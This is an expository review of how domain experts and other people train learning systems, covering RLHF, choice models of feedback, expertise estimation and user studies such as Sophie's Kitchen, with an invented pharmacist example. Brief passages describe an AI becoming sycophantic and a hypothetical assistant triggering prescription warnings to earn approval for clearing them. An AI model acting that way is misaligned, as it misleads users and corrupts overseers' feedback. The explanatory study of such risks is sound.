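# Domain experts as teachers of learning systems: training signals and their oversight

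## Who teaches a learning system, and how

A learning system is software that gets its behaviour from examples and people's reactions, not only from rules a programmer wrote. For a long time, the system's developers, or people following their instructions, supplied most of the examples and reactions. Increasingly, domain experts supply them. A domain expert is a person the software is for, such as a doctor, lawyer or laboratory technician, who knows the subject, does not build machine learning systems, and corrects the software while working with it. Whoever gives the feedback is the teacher, and the system that the feedback changes is the learner.

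In an invented case, a hospital pharmacist works with a prescribing assistant, a language model that reads a patient's record and proposes a drug and a dose. It proposes ibuprofen for an 82-year-old woman whose kidneys are failing. Ibuprofen can damage weak kidneys further, so the pharmacist types "not for this patient", orders paracetamol and moves on to the next record. This is informal teaching, which means feedback that a person gives during use or conversation, without a labelling guide. What the assistant learns from this feedback depends on how the system processes it, which the pharmacist never sees.

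### How feedback changes a model

A model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, that turn an input into an output. Training changes these numbers. In a labelled example, the input comes with a label, the output that somebody judged to be right. A training program runs the model on the input, measures how far the output is from the label, and shifts the parameters slightly to reduce the error. After many repetitions, the model tends to do well on inputs that resemble the examples. When the model writes text, the label is also text. Lambert's (2025) textbook on training language models, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes an update that works token by token (a token is a word or part of one), making the model more likely to continue as the example does. A developer-supplied label is a judgement on a chosen example. The system's builders collect these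 judgements under written instructions and check them before training.

Evaluative feedback indicates how good an action or answer was, but not what would have been better. *TAMER* (Knox and Stone, 2008) describes a simple version. A human trainer watches a program act and sends positive or negative signals. The program uses these signals to model what the trainer rewards, then picks the action it predicts will earn the most reward. Playing Tetris, the program cleared more than 50 lines on average by its third game, which Knox and Stone estimated was an order of magnitude faster than the best programs that learned alone. The trainers only needed an opinion of each move, which took little professional knowledge because the task was a computer game.

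People can't rate every answer a large language model gives in training, so reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a second model, the reward model, to predict their judgments and uses its scores instead. The standard example is InstructGPT, which Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) built at OpenAI and described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. Its teachers were about 40 contractors who had passed a screening test. OpenAI chose them for their sensitivity to the preferences of different groups and their ability to identify harmful output, not for knowledge of a profession.

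The contractors first wrote model answers, and the developers trained GPT-3 on these as labelled examples, using about 13,000 prompts. Next the contractors ranked between four and nine of the model's answers to the same prompt. A ranking of four yields six pairs and a ranking of nine yields 36, so a modest amount of reading produced a great many comparisons. The reward model gives each answer a score r, and the gap between two scores stands for the odds that a person prefers one answer to the other:

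P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

When two answers have equal scores, each has an even chance of being preferred. A lead of one point raises the higher-scoring answer's chance to about 73%, and a lead of two raises it to about 88%. Training adjusts the scores until the predicted choices fit those the contractors made. In the last step, the language model answered about 31,000 prompts that had no human judgements attached. The reward model scored the answers, and the training program adjusted the language model's parameters to raise the scores, with a penalty for differing too much from the model produced in the first step. The contractors later preferred the answers of a small InstructGPT model to those of a GPT-3 model more than a hundred times its size.

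In the last step of this procedure, the learner is trained against a prediction of human judgement, with no human present to object. The comparisons are also relative. As Lambert points out, the preferred answer need not be correct, only better than the others on offer, so a pharmacist who picks the milder of two wrong doses still supplies a usable training pair.

### Corrections that stay outside the model

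All of these methods change the model's parameters, and the change lasts until further training disturbs it. Many assistants instead save a correction as text in a memory or instruction file, without changing the model, and the software adds that text to the model's input with a later request. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), a benchmark for language-model agents, counts both as learning. It defines the learner at stage n as parameters θₙ and a persistent state sₙ held outside them. An update uses new experience eₙ to change the parameters, the state, or both.

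The two can look identical on the teacher's screen, but they behave differently afterwards. Text in front of the model doesn't change its parameters, so its benefit does not automatically outlast the text, as *Cortex* (2026) notes. If the line about ibuprofen is deleted, the assistant is back where it started. To undo a change to the parameters, somebody has to train the model again or restore an older copy. *Cortex* describes a method for moving lessons from text into parameters, and scores it by two measures that would suit any correction: how much of the improvement remains once the text is gone, and how much of the model's performance remains on questions the lesson was not about. The second measure matters because new training can wipe out old abilities. *A Survey of Agent Memory in the Second Half* (2026) calls this "catastrophic forgetting" and lists it as the problem that methods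 of continual training try to avoid.

Anyone with access can read a text file, but that doesn't make it safe, because a person or program still has to decide when each note applies. *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning* (2026) gives the example of a coding agent that learns a repair rule from one kind of bug and then, through a shared memory, has the rule inserted into its prompts for quite different bugs. On the ward, the equivalent would be a note about one woman's kidneys appearing in the advice for a young man with a sprained ankle. Notes can also get worse as they are edited. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026) followed agents that kept rewriting their own stored lessons, and found that they grouped unlike cases together and generalized lessons too far. In the clearest case, an agent got worse at the problems its notes came from. In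 both papers the feedback came from the tasks rather than from a domain expert, so they bear on how corrections are stored and not on how good they are.

### One remark, four readings

A system could treat the pharmacist's four words as a label marking ibuprofen as a wrong answer for this record. Training on it would make ibuprofen less likely for similar records, but the label does not specify which similarity matters. It might be the patient's kidneys or age, another drug on the list, or an incidental detail of how that ward fills in its forms.

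If the system treats the pharmacist's remark as a rule, the remark goes into the memory file and needs a condition that specifies when it applies. "No ibuprofen for this woman", "no ibuprofen for patients with poor kidney function" and "no ibuprofen for anyone over 80" all fit what happened. The first is too narrow to help any other patient, and the last would deny the drug to people who could take it. The pharmacist meant the second but didn't say so, because any colleague would have understood.

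The order for paracetamol suggests a preference for paracetamol over ibuprofen for this record. Reward models train on pairs like this, but the pair doesn't show whether the rejected drug is slightly worse or could put the patient on dialysis.

The remark may also have been a complaint, perhaps because the pharmacist had already dismissed the same suggestion twice that morning. A system that registers only the displeasure may learn to make fewer suggestions or to back down sooner. Backing down sooner can turn into sycophancy, which means agreeing with or flattering users even when doing so is inaccurate or against their interests. People often have mixed motives when they give feedback. *Machine Teaching by Domain Experts* (Pinhanez, 2019) cites earlier studies in which people who were asked only for labels used the feedback channel for several overlapping purposes.

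The pharmacist might instead have overwritten the order without typing anything. A system can still infer a judgement from that, which is called implicit feedback. *Evaluation of Interactive Machine Learning Systems* (Boukhelifa, Bezerianos and Lutton, 2018) takes the distinction between explicit and implicit feedback from research on search engines. People who give explicit feedback know that the system will treat it as a judgement, while people who give implicit feedback are doing their own task and may not know that they are teaching the system. Of the 19 systems reviewed, seven relied on implicit feedback, eight on explicit feedback and four on both.

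### Two routes from expert to model

An expert's knowledge can reach a model directly or through developers. *Power to the People* (Amershi, Cakmak and colleagues, 2014) describes a case of the second route, in which machine learning practitioners worked with biochemists to sort proteins into groups. The practitioners would compute a grouping, then meet the biochemists, who told them that two proteins belonged together or that a group was too small. The practitioners then adjusted the settings and computed a new grouping for the next meeting. They found this so slow that they wrote new algorithms intended to let people try many groupings, and add their own constraints, in a single sitting.

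| | Through developers | Directly |
|---|---|---|
| Who picks the cases | Developers, from a pool they assembled | The teacher, or whatever the working day brings |
| Who writes the instructions | Developers, often at length | Usually nobody |
| Form of the signal | Fixed in advance: a label, a ranking, a score | Open: corrections, remarks, examples, ratings, silence |
| Does the teacher see the learner respond? | Seldom, or weeks later | Often at once, if the system updates at once |
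| Who checks the result | Developers, on cases they kept out of training | Often only the teacher |

To train InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues took prompts from customers, removed near-duplicates and kept at most 200 per customer. They gave contractors detailed written instructions for each task and answered their questions in a shared chat room. They found that two contractors agreed 72.6% of the time, and they tested the finished model on prompts from customers whose data had not been used in training. Developers can also turn an expert's knowledge into a rubric, a written list of criteria that a person or another model uses to grade answers.

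Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that, despite all this care, the people judging the answers had not written the prompts and had to guess what the customer wanted. A pharmacist judging an answer to their own question doesn't have to guess. However, Lambert, crediting John Schulman with the idea, lists it as an open question whether the same person should write a prompt and judge the answers, because a model that learns from the asker's approval may learn to please the asker.

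The bottom row of the table seems the most consequential. Developers who collect labels can discard a bad batch before it reaches the model. On the direct route, the same person may supply the correction, notice its effect and decide that all is well. Feedback is unmonitored when nobody but the teacher checks it or its effect. The teacher may also see only the immediate effects. The pharmacist sees the next proposal, but by evening the patient may be on another ward, and the pharmacist might never learn whether her pain eased or her kidneys kept working. Outcome visibility, meaning whether the teacher can see if the task was really done, varies a great deal between jobs.

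Real systems mix the routes. A thumbs-down button under an answer is informal teaching, since it takes the user one click and comes with no guide. Developers still decide how to use the click. Lambert writes that, depending on the application, they may train later models on such data or use it only to compare models.

### From knowledge engineers to live feedback

The first intermediaries between experts and machines were knowledge engineers, who interviewed experts and wrote down what they knew as rules for a program to follow. Pinhanez suspects that relying on an outsider to gather and structure this knowledge prevented successful systems in most fields, and argues for letting experts teach machines directly. One old method, ripple-down rules, did let experts add a rule themselves whenever the program made a mistake.

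With machine learning, developers began asking experts for data instead of rules. In the standard procedure, the expert prepared training data and an algorithm used it to build a classifier, a program that sorts cases into categories. In *Interactive machine learning*, a working paper from the University of Waikato, Ware, Frank and colleagues (2000) had users build the classifier by hand on a two-dimensional display. Even users without knowledge of the subject often built good classifiers when a few attributes were enough to predict the category. The standard algorithms did better when many attributes interacted.

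Historical accounts usually credit the term "interactive machine learning" to Fails and Olsen (2003), in *Interactive Machine Learning*. The Waikato title is three years older, and Amershi and colleagues say only that Fails and Olsen introduced the term to the human-computer interaction community. Fails and Olsen did set the pattern that later work followed. Their tool, Crayons, let people with no background in machine learning teach a program to pick things out of a picture by painting on it. Knox's lecture slides, also titled *Interactive Machine Learning*, reproduce an example from the paper in which a user dabs a little paint on a hand and a little on the background. The program colours in the rest but misses much of the skin. After the user paints over the missed parts, the program mistakes some background for skin, and another correction brings it close. The user never chooses a dataset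 in advance, because each mistake shows where the next example should go.

The 2014 survey by Amershi and colleagues gave interactive machine learning its usual description, as training in which each update is rapid, focused on one aspect of the model, and too small to transform it alone. The person sees what the system does, responds, and soon sees the effect. The related term machine teaching refers to building a model by giving it examples, features and explanations through an interface, though mathematicians also use it for the study of optimal training sets. In a footnote, Amershi and colleagues restrict their survey to people consciously trying to improve the learner, and Knox likewise requires that the human mean to teach. Both definitions exclude a pharmacist who silently overwrites an order with no intention of teaching the system.

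Commercial developers have since made more use of both experts and ordinary users. The data for the most popular language models now comes from professional workforces, according to Lambert, and developers increasingly pay credentialled experts to take part. A typical contract for preference data runs for about six weeks, with a delivery each week. The applications also ask ordinary users which of two answers they prefer. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), another textbook, describes RLHF in production as an ongoing process in which developers keep renewing the preference data and the reward models. A reaction that someone gives at work today can therefore help shape the version everyone uses later, if the developers choose to use it.

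## Formal models of what feedback means

The pharmacist's "not for this patient" could be a label, a rule, a preference or a complaint. To learn from it, a program needs an assumption about how teachers produce feedback: what they do when an answer is good, what they do when it is bad, and how often they make mistakes. Programs contain such an assumption even when their builders never wrote it down. If they add up thumbs-up clicks, for instance, they are assuming that people click because the answer was good, not because it was short or arrived quickly.

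If a program makes a wrong assumption about what feedback means, it learns the wrong thing, and more feedback of the same kind only reinforces the error. Formal models express the assumption as an equation, so anyone can work out what a given teacher would teach a given learner. The teachers in this research are mostly mathematical models too, though studies occasionally use crowd workers, students or amateur dog trainers.

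### The standard choice model

When a teacher compares two answers, the usual assumption is that the better one wins more often, but not always:

P(prefer 1) = exp(βr₁) / (exp(βr₁) + exp(βr₂))

Here r₁ and r₂ are the rewards of the two answers, which measure how good each one is by the teacher's own standards, and exp(x) is e (about 2.718) raised to the power x. The parameter β, which researchers call rationality, sets how closely the teacher's choices follow the rewards. InstructGPT's reward model is based on the same formula, with β fixed at 1.

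If answer 1 has a reward of 1 and answer 2 has a reward of 0, a teacher with β = 3 picks answer 1 about 95% of the time, and a teacher with β = 0.3 picks it about 57% of the time. A teacher with β = 0 picks each answer half the time.

Psychologists and economists used this formula long before anyone trained a language model with it, and *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) describes it as still the most common way to model human feedback. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) offers this justification: if all you know about people is that their choices fall short of the best available by some average amount, the formula is the description that assumes the least beyond that. A larger shortfall means a smaller β.

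The value of β also determines how much a single answer should count. Suppose a program has to work out which of two doses is better, given that they differ by one point. An answer from the β = 3 teacher multiplies the odds in favour of the chosen dose by e³, or about 20. An answer from the β = 0.3 teacher multiplies them by about 1.35, so ten agreeing answers from this teacher count as much as one from the first.

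Developers commonly ignore which teacher gave each answer and fit one curve to all the answers. If one β = 3 teacher and two β = 0.3 teachers answer equally often, the group picks the better answer 70% of the time, a rate that matches none of the three. *PEBS* (2026) criticizes standard RLHF training for this reason, since the pooled reward model fits an average rater who matches no actual person.

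The damage is greater when one teacher's reliability changes with the subject. The formula multiplies β by the difference between the two rewards, so a teacher's choices reveal only the product. Suppose the pharmacist has β = 3 for kidney doses and β = 0.3 for skin creams, but the program assumes β = 1 for both. If the better option is worth one point more in each subject, the program will, given enough answers, estimate the gap at 3 for the kidney dose and 0.3 for the cream. Because it interprets the pharmacist's unfamiliarity with creams as a small difference in their value, it will give up a much better cream for a slightly better kidney dose.

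### The expertise problem

In *The Expertise Problem*, Daniels-Koch and Freedman (2022) modelled this unevenness by replacing the single β with a function that takes the two options being compared and returns the teacher's reliability on that pair. Each teacher's function is bell-shaped, highest at the centre of the teacher's speciality and lower for questions further away. Some questions are so far from every available teacher's speciality that all of the teachers are close to guessing. The learning program has to decide which questions to put to which teachers without seeing any of these functions, a task the paper calls the expertise problem.

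They tested it on four synthetic teachers, each a copy of the formula with its hills in different places. The two simulated control tasks were keeping a pole upright on a moving cart and making a two-legged figure walk. The learner was PEBBLE, at the time a leading algorithm for learning from comparisons. It sent each comparison either to a teacher chosen at random or to the teacher with the highest β for that comparison. The table gives the mean and standard deviation of the final reward over five runs.

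| Task | Random teacher | Most expert teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Pole on a cart | 396 ± 338 | 756 ± 334 |
| Walking figure | 259 ± 186 | 890 ± 95 |

The result for the walking figure is hard to attribute to chance. For the cart, the gap is only about as large as the spread between runs, and five runs are too few to be sure the gap is real.

The choice of questions also affected the scores. Daniels-Koch and Freedman tried asking teachers to compare only similar stretches of behaviour, reasoning that two similar options are likely to fall within one teacher's speciality. This raised the walking score to 950 but cut the cart score to 580, possibly because comparing near-identical options provides little information. Combining this rule with a preference for questions on which the reward model was uncertain gave scores of 939 for walking and 794 for the cart.

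This is early work on small simulated bodies, and in the better condition the program read each teacher's β directly. No real system can do this because, as Daniels-Koch and Freedman acknowledge, a person's β is implicit in how the person decides. The simulation measures how much a program loses by treating all teachers alike, at least when their specialities are as clear-cut as these. Daniels-Koch and Freedman left open how to recover any of that loss with real people, but suggested looking at how much a teacher's answers vary across similar questions, or training a model of expertise alongside the reward model.

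The most reliable teacher is also not always the right one to ask. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* that a comparison with a nearly certain outcome adds little information about the rewards. A teacher with β = 10 would choose the better dose more than 99% of the time whether it was better by half a point or by a whole one. Those choices show which dose is better but reveal almost nothing about the size of the difference. The teacher's occasional mistakes reveal more about it, because they are more frequent when two options are close. So a program that always consults the best pharmacist may learn that ibuprofen is worse than paracetamol for this woman without learning how much worse.

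### Estimating who knows what

Since 2025 several groups have tried to estimate reliability from the feedback itself. Ghiasvand, Beliaev and colleagues (2026), in *REALM*, treat each label as a mixture of knowledge and guesswork:

P(label y) = w · P_model(y) + (1 − w) / K

K is the number of possible labels, P_model(y) is the probability that the model in training gives to label y, and w is the annotator's expertise, from 0 to 1. (The paper calls it β, but it runs on a different scale from the β above.) At w = 1 the annotator's labels follow the model's predictions, and at w = 0 the annotator picks at random. Training adjusts the model and every annotator's w together. Annotators whose labels fit what the model is learning get a higher w, and their labels then influence the model more. Training needs a record of who gave which label, but not a set of correct answers.

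Despite its circularity, the method worked on real crowd workers. In one test, the workers had judged whether comments on Wikipedia's discussion pages were personal attacks. Out of 4,048 workers, Ghiasvand and colleagues kept the 150 who agreed most with a reference answer and the 150 who agreed least. With one label per comment, a model trained this way classified 92.4% of test comments correctly, against 84.7% for ordinary training. Selecting these two extremes favors the method. The advantage disappeared on another dataset, where 82 trained raters were all about equally good. The equation predicts this result, so a department of equally competent specialists would gain nothing from the method.

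In simulations with three annotators of known expertise, the estimates ranked them correctly every time. With five or ten annotators, the correlation between the estimated and true rankings was between 0.82 and 1, where 1 is a perfect match. The values of w were less reliable. On a task with two possible answers, an annotator who was right nine times in ten received a w of 0.28, because guesses are hard to distinguish from judgements when there are only two options. Thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings and pairwise comparisons also have two options, so this weakness would matter for most informal teaching. The gains also shrank when each simulated annotator made one fixed, predictable kind of error. And w is a single number per person, or per person and task if the questions have already been sorted into tasks, so it can't reflect that the pharmacist knows kidneys but not skin unless those subjects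 are separate tasks.

Liu, Lu and Sun (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, stay closer to the choice model. They model β as a function of information about the teacher, such as age or other background, and estimate that function and the rewards together, adjusting each in turn. β may be zero or negative. A teacher with β = −3 picks the better of our two answers only 5% of the time, and Liu, Lu and Sun describe such behaviour as non-expert or even adversarial.

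If β can be negative, reversing the sign of every reward and every β leaves all the predicted choices unchanged, so the data cannot show whether a dissenter or the majority is wrong. Liu, Lu and Sun avoid this problem by requiring part of the reliability function to be known in advance, and they note that the reliabilities and the rewards would otherwise be indistinguishable. On a ward, this means somebody has to decide beforehand whose judgement counts as a fair starting point. Otherwise, nobody could tell from the data whether a specialist who disagrees with all their colleagues is right or is deliberately giving wrong answers.

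All these estimates also assume that teachers are aiming at the same rewards and differ only by noise. The alternative is to let the rewards differ. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* builds on LoRe, a method that learns a small set of basic reward functions from many annotators and describes each new person as a blend of them. A handful of comparisons can be enough to estimate a new person's blend. Which approach suits a profession depends on why its members disagree, and interviews with experts are better evidence about that than these equations.

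### Praise as payment and praise as a sign

Besides making comparisons, a teacher can praise or scold each step of a longer task. A program can treat this feedback in two different ways, and *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (Ho, Cushman and colleagues, 2019) formalised both. Its running example is Fido, a dog whose owner wants him to walk along a path to the house and keep off the flowerbeds.

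A reward-maximising learner treats feedback as something to collect. It values an action a in situation s by the feedback f that follows now, plus the most it can expect to collect afterwards:

Q(sₜ, aₜ) = fₜ + max E[γfₜ₊₁ + γ²fₜ₊₂ + …]

Here t is the step number, E is the expected value, and the maximum is taken over all the ways the learner could behave from then on. The discount γ, between 0 and 1, makes later feedback count less than immediate feedback. The learner picks the action with the highest Q.

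An action-signalling learner treats feedback as a clue to what the teacher wants. It keeps a probability for every possible target behaviour π*, and updates these probabilities after each piece of feedback:

P(π* | history) ∝ P(π*) × P(f₁ | s₁, a₁, π*) × P(f₂ | s₂, a₂, π*) × …

The first term on the right is the learner's belief before any feedback. Each later term is the probability that the teacher would have reacted as they did if π* were the goal. Ho and colleagues used an S-shaped curve for those terms. For feedback f between −1 and +1, the likelihood is 1 / (1 + e^(−2f)) if the action was correct and 1 / (1 + e^(2f)) if it was not. Full praise (f = +1) multiplies the odds that the action was correct by about 7.4, while feedback of zero leaves them unchanged.

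The two learners end up behaving the same way on a task with a single decision, but they can behave differently on a task with several steps. Suppose the owner gives +1 for every step towards the house and −0.5 for every step away from it, the discount factor is 0.9, and the lesson ends when Fido reaches the house. Fido is now one step from the door.

- Walking in earns +1 and ends the lesson, so finishing is worth 1.
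- Stepping back costs 0.5, and stepping forward again earns 1, which the discount reduces to 0.9. One lap therefore brings in 0.4 and leaves Fido where he started, two steps later, when everything is worth 0.9² = 0.81 as much. If V is the value of going round for ever, V = 0.4 + 0.81V, which gives V = 0.4 / 0.19, or about 2.1.

A reward-maximising Fido never goes indoors, because the owner has created a positive reward cycle by praising exactly the right steps. An action-signalling Fido, given the same praise and scolding, works out that forward is right and back is wrong, and walks in.

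Ho and colleagues prove the general result that a reward-maximising learner cannot end up with the target behaviour if a teacher's fixed pattern of feedback contains a positive reward cycle. Such a cycle is a path that returns to its starting point, departs from the target behaviour somewhere, and earns more discounted reward than the target behaviour would. The result follows because the learner settles on whatever earns the most reward from every position, and a positive reward cycle means the target behaviour falls short of that from at least one position.

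In this example, the owner can make the lap worth less than going in by penalizing each step back by more than about 0.71, or by praising only the arrival. A less patient dog, with a discount factor below about 0.82, would also go in. Ho and colleagues tested each of their learning algorithms with 1,000 simulated teachers of each of two kinds. Teachers who gave a large reward for reaching the house by the path and otherwise only punished mistakes got every algorithm to the goal, including the action-signalling ones. Teachers who rewarded each correct step succeeded mainly with the action-signalling learners. The failure therefore comes from a mismatch between teacher and learner, not from a defect in either kind of learner. Most of the online workers in their experiments created cycles like the dog's lap.

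*Social is special* (Ho, MacGlashan and colleagues, 2017), an earlier theoretical paper by some of the same researchers, argues that it is usually better to treat feedback as information than as reward. It describes a student whose mentor praises short, clear sentences. The mentor eventually stops reading the student's work, but the student goes on writing short sentences. A pure reward-maximiser should drop the habit, as an animal gives up a path that no longer leads to food. People keep it because they took the praise as information about good writing. An assistant that went on learning from the pharmacist's approval, and treated it as reward, would likewise have no reason to stay careful about kidneys once the pharmacist stopped commenting.

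RLHF, as OpenAI used it for InstructGPT, treats feedback as both evidence and reward. It uses contractors' rankings as evidence when fitting the reward model, then maximises the reward model's scores. The system can't return to an earlier state to collect the same reward again, because this kind of training usually treats each prompt as a separate episode. That becomes possible once an assistant acts over many steps. For example, an assistant that earned approval each time it cleared a warning from a prescription would gain by triggering the warning first.

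### Corrections, demonstrations and silence

Jeon and colleagues proposed a single scheme for all these signals, which they call reward-rational choice. Whatever the teacher does, the program treats it as a choice from a set of things the teacher could have done, and assumes that better options were more likely:

P(c) = exp(β · r(ψ(c))) / Σ exp(β · r(ψ(c′)))

The sum runs over every option c′ in the choice set. The function ψ, called the grounding, translates an option into the machine's behaviour, because a reward can be assigned to a robot's path but not to a shove or a word. With two options and no translation, the formula reduces to the standard choice model. The examples come from robotics.

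| Feedback | What the teacher could have chosen | What the choice stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | Either of two behaviours on show | That behaviour |
| Demonstration | Any behaviour the teacher could have performed | That behaviour |
| Physical correction | Any push on the robot | The robot's path, bent smoothly to fit the push |
| Off switch | Switching off, or leaving the robot alone | Stopping here, or carrying on |
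| Praise or punishment | +1 or −1 | What the robot did (+1), or what the teacher had expected (−1) |

A demonstration carries more evidence than a comparison because the teacher chose it from many more alternatives. In simulations, Jeon and colleagues found that demonstrations were the most informative feedback to request early on, while comparisons were more useful later, for fine-tuning. The type of feedback a teacher chooses can also be evidence. Switching a robot off instead of nudging it suggests that a nudge would not have been enough.

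Under this scheme, the pharmacist who replaced ibuprofen with paracetamol also turned down a smaller dose of ibuprofen, so the program can infer that the problem was the drug and not the amount. But if the ordering screen has no field for changing the dose, the pharmacist never had that option, and the inference has no basis. Jeon and colleagues identify this risk when the program has to guess the choice set, meaning the options the person had. They also warn that with a wrong model of the human, a robot may infer a worse reward than a designer could have written by hand.

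Silence is a choice as well, and Loftin, MacGlashan and colleagues (2014), in *A Strategy-Aware Technique for Learning Behaviors from Discrete Human Feedback*, worked out what it is worth. Their teacher misjudges an action with probability ε. On judging an action correct, the teacher stays silent with probability μ⁺, and on judging it wrong, with probability μ⁻. So:

P(silence | action correct) = (1 − ε)μ⁺ + εμ⁻

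P(silence | action wrong) = εμ⁺ + (1 − ε)μ⁻

A teacher who nearly always praises good work and seldom mentions bad work might have μ⁺ = 0.1, μ⁻ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1. Silence then follows 18% of correct actions and 82% of wrong ones, so it is strong evidence of a mistake. If the teacher speaks up only to complain, silence is instead evidence that the action was correct. If μ⁺ and μ⁻ are equal, silence gives no information about whether the action was correct.

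Loftin and colleagues tested this with university students and amateur dog trainers, who taught an animated dog to chase rats from a field. The most common strategy was praising good moves and ignoring bad ones, followed by responding to both (125 to 93). A learner built on these equations reached a fully correct policy in 53% of sessions, while two learners that treated feedback as numbers to add up did so in 17% and 19%. In a second study, with dog trainers only, a version that inferred each trainer's habits during training succeeded in 50% of sessions, compared with 23% for a version with fixed assumptions.

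The trainers' only task was to watch the dog, and the equations do not account for a teacher who is sometimes inattentive. A pharmacist who says nothing may approve, may not have looked, or may be on the telephone.

### Reliable is not the same as right

The reward r in these models is the teacher's own view of what is good, and β measures how faithfully the teacher's choices express that view. Daniels-Koch and Freedman likewise define expertise as the ability to judge reliably by one's underlying preferences. A doctor who always follows a withdrawn guideline would therefore have a very high β, and a program that gives more weight to teachers with higher β would give this doctor's outdated advice the most weight.

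*Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (2025) separates an expert's competence, its counterpart to β, from how well the expert's knowledge matches the real environment. One practical way to estimate competence is to measure how varied the expert's actions are. The more evenly they are spread over the possibilities, the lower the estimate, so an expert who acts from rigid habit looks competent. The match between knowledge and environment is a separate parameter, and with data from only one expert in one environment, the uncertainty of any estimate of it could be infinite. The paper's algorithm tolerated wrong values of this parameter in experiments, but that does not help determine whether a given doctor is up to date.

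The models also assume that teachers see more than they often do. In Daniels-Koch and Freedman's simulation, a teacher's answer depends on the total reward of everything that happened in the stretches of behaviour being compared. The pharmacist often has only the proposed order to judge. The standard choice model doesn't distinguish a teacher who knows how things turned out from one who is judging by appearances.

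Combining signals requires another assumption. Jeon and colleagues multiply the probabilities of separate pieces of feedback, which is valid only if the pieces are independent given the reward. If a pharmacist misreads one laboratory result and then corrects three orders because of it, the program will count that one mistake as three pieces of evidence.

Daniels-Koch and Freedman proposed experiments with people that could test these assumptions. Researchers could use human experts on tasks that need special knowledge, train people to judge different tasks, or deliberately give each teacher only part of the information. In their own simulation, Daniels-Koch and Freedman placed the hills by hand, evenly spaced and all of the same height, but knowledge within a real profession is unlikely to be divided so neatly.

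## Experiments on how people give feedback

Since 2006, researchers have tested assumptions like these by giving people a simple learner, a task and a way to reward or punish the learner, and then recording every signal. The learners were game characters, robots and image classifiers, not language models. Most participants were crowd workers, students or other volunteers, and few were domain experts. Any adult could do the tasks, such as baking a cake in a video game or walking a cartoon dog home. Because the teachers knew the right answer and could see the result, the experiments show how people give feedback when they know exactly what they want. They don't test how people teach when they are unsure what is right or never learn how things turned out, and both problems matter on a hospital ward.

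### Sophie's Kitchen

Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal (2006), in *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, asked 18 people to teach a game character called Sophie to bake a cake. Sophie had to put flour and eggs in a bowl, stir them, move the batter to a tray and put the tray in the oven. The kitchen had about 10,000 possible states, and some mistakes, such as putting the eggs in the oven, ended the attempt. Players could use a slider at any moment to send a reward between −1 and +1, and could click on an object to make the message about that object, but they could not tell Sophie what to do. The instructions described the reward messages as feedback. On a scale of 1 to 7, players rated their experience with machine learning at 3.7 on average, with wide variation. All but one of the players taught Sophie the task.

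Sophie ran on Q-learning, a standard algorithm for learning to maximise reward. The program kept an estimate of how much reward each action would lead to in each situation. After an action, it moved that estimate 30% of the way towards the sum of the reward just received and 75% of the highest estimate for any action in the next situation. It then picked the action with the highest estimate, choosing at random among near-ties. The program did not use information about which object a player had clicked. Thomaz and colleagues recorded the clicks only to find out what players were trying to communicate.

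Fifteen of the 18 players rewarded the bowl or the tray while it was still empty on the shelf. Sophie had done nothing with it yet, so the reward must have been a hint about what to pick up next, and many players confirmed in interviews that they had used object rewards this way. Q-learning can't use the reward as a hint, because it credits each reward to the action just taken. Suppose Sophie has just turned to face the shelf, all the estimates are zero, and a player sends +1 for the bowl. The estimate for turning to the shelf rises to 0.3, but the estimate for picking up the bowl stays at zero, the same as the estimate for picking up the spoon.

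On average, 69.8% of a player's rewards were positive. Sophie's improvement can't fully explain this, because most players already favoured positive rewards in the first quarter of training, well before Sophie was behaving correctly. Some players believed that Sophie would learn better from praise. Thomaz and colleagues also suspected that players gave up on punishment because Sophie showed no immediate reaction to it. But the program treats encouragement and approval as the same signal, so a reward meant as encouragement after a useless step raises the estimate for that step above those for untried alternatives and makes the program more likely to repeat it.

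The number of rewards per action rose over the first three quarters of training, and for many players it approached or passed one. Thomaz and colleagues had expected players to give less feedback as the novelty wore off. Players said they gave more once they realised it was helping, even though Sophie did not react at once. Giving more feedback later suits Q-learning badly, because early rewards help it more than late ones. A software fault interrupted four sessions, so some of the analysis covers only 13 people.

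### Changing the learner to suit the teacher

Over time, players also stopped clicking on particular objects because they had noticed that it made no difference. They were adapting to what they could see of the learner, which suggested two remedies: giving each kind of message its own channel and making the learner easier to understand.

Thomaz and Breazeal (2006) tried the first remedy in a follow-up also titled *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*. In the new version, players could right-click an object to suggest using it next, and the program chose an action involving that object if it could. The hint changed which actions Sophie tried but not its value estimates. A second user study found significant improvements on several measures, which Thomaz (2006) lists in the doctoral thesis *Socially Guided Machine Learning*. Sophie needed fewer actions and attempts, failed less often,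 and reached the first success sooner. Learning improved both when an expert trained 20 agents under a strict protocol and when ordinary players did the training.

For the second remedy, Thomaz made Sophie look back and forth between objects when several actions seemed equally good. Players who saw this gaze gave more guidance when Sophie was uncertain, and less when it was not, than players who did not see it (one-sided p = 0.027 and 0.015). The evidence is a little weaker than it appears, because a choice among exactly three actions counted as both high and low uncertainty.

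In another version, when a player punished an action, Sophie reversed it on the next step if possible, for instance by putting down what it had just picked up. Thomaz reports that treating praise and punishment differently in this way made learning more efficient and robust. In a later study by the same group, people sent less encouragement through the reward channel when they had a separate button for it.

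An experiment with a physical robot gave clearer evidence of what a teacher gains from seeing the learner's state. Thomaz asked volunteers to teach Leonardo, a robot with an expressive face, the names of three buttons and then have it switch them all on. In one condition the robot looked where the person pointed, nodded, and made a puzzled gesture when it had not understood. In the other it looked straight ahead and showed what it knew only when asked. Among the 18 people whose sessions counted, teaching took an average of 105 seconds with the expressive robot and 176 with the unexpressive one, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.082). The gap was wider in sessions with at least two errors (112 seconds against 293), though the averages imply that these groups had only six and four people respectively. Teachers of the unexpressive robot often didn't notice that it had learned a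 name wrongly until it acted on the mistake, and by then the cause was harder to find.

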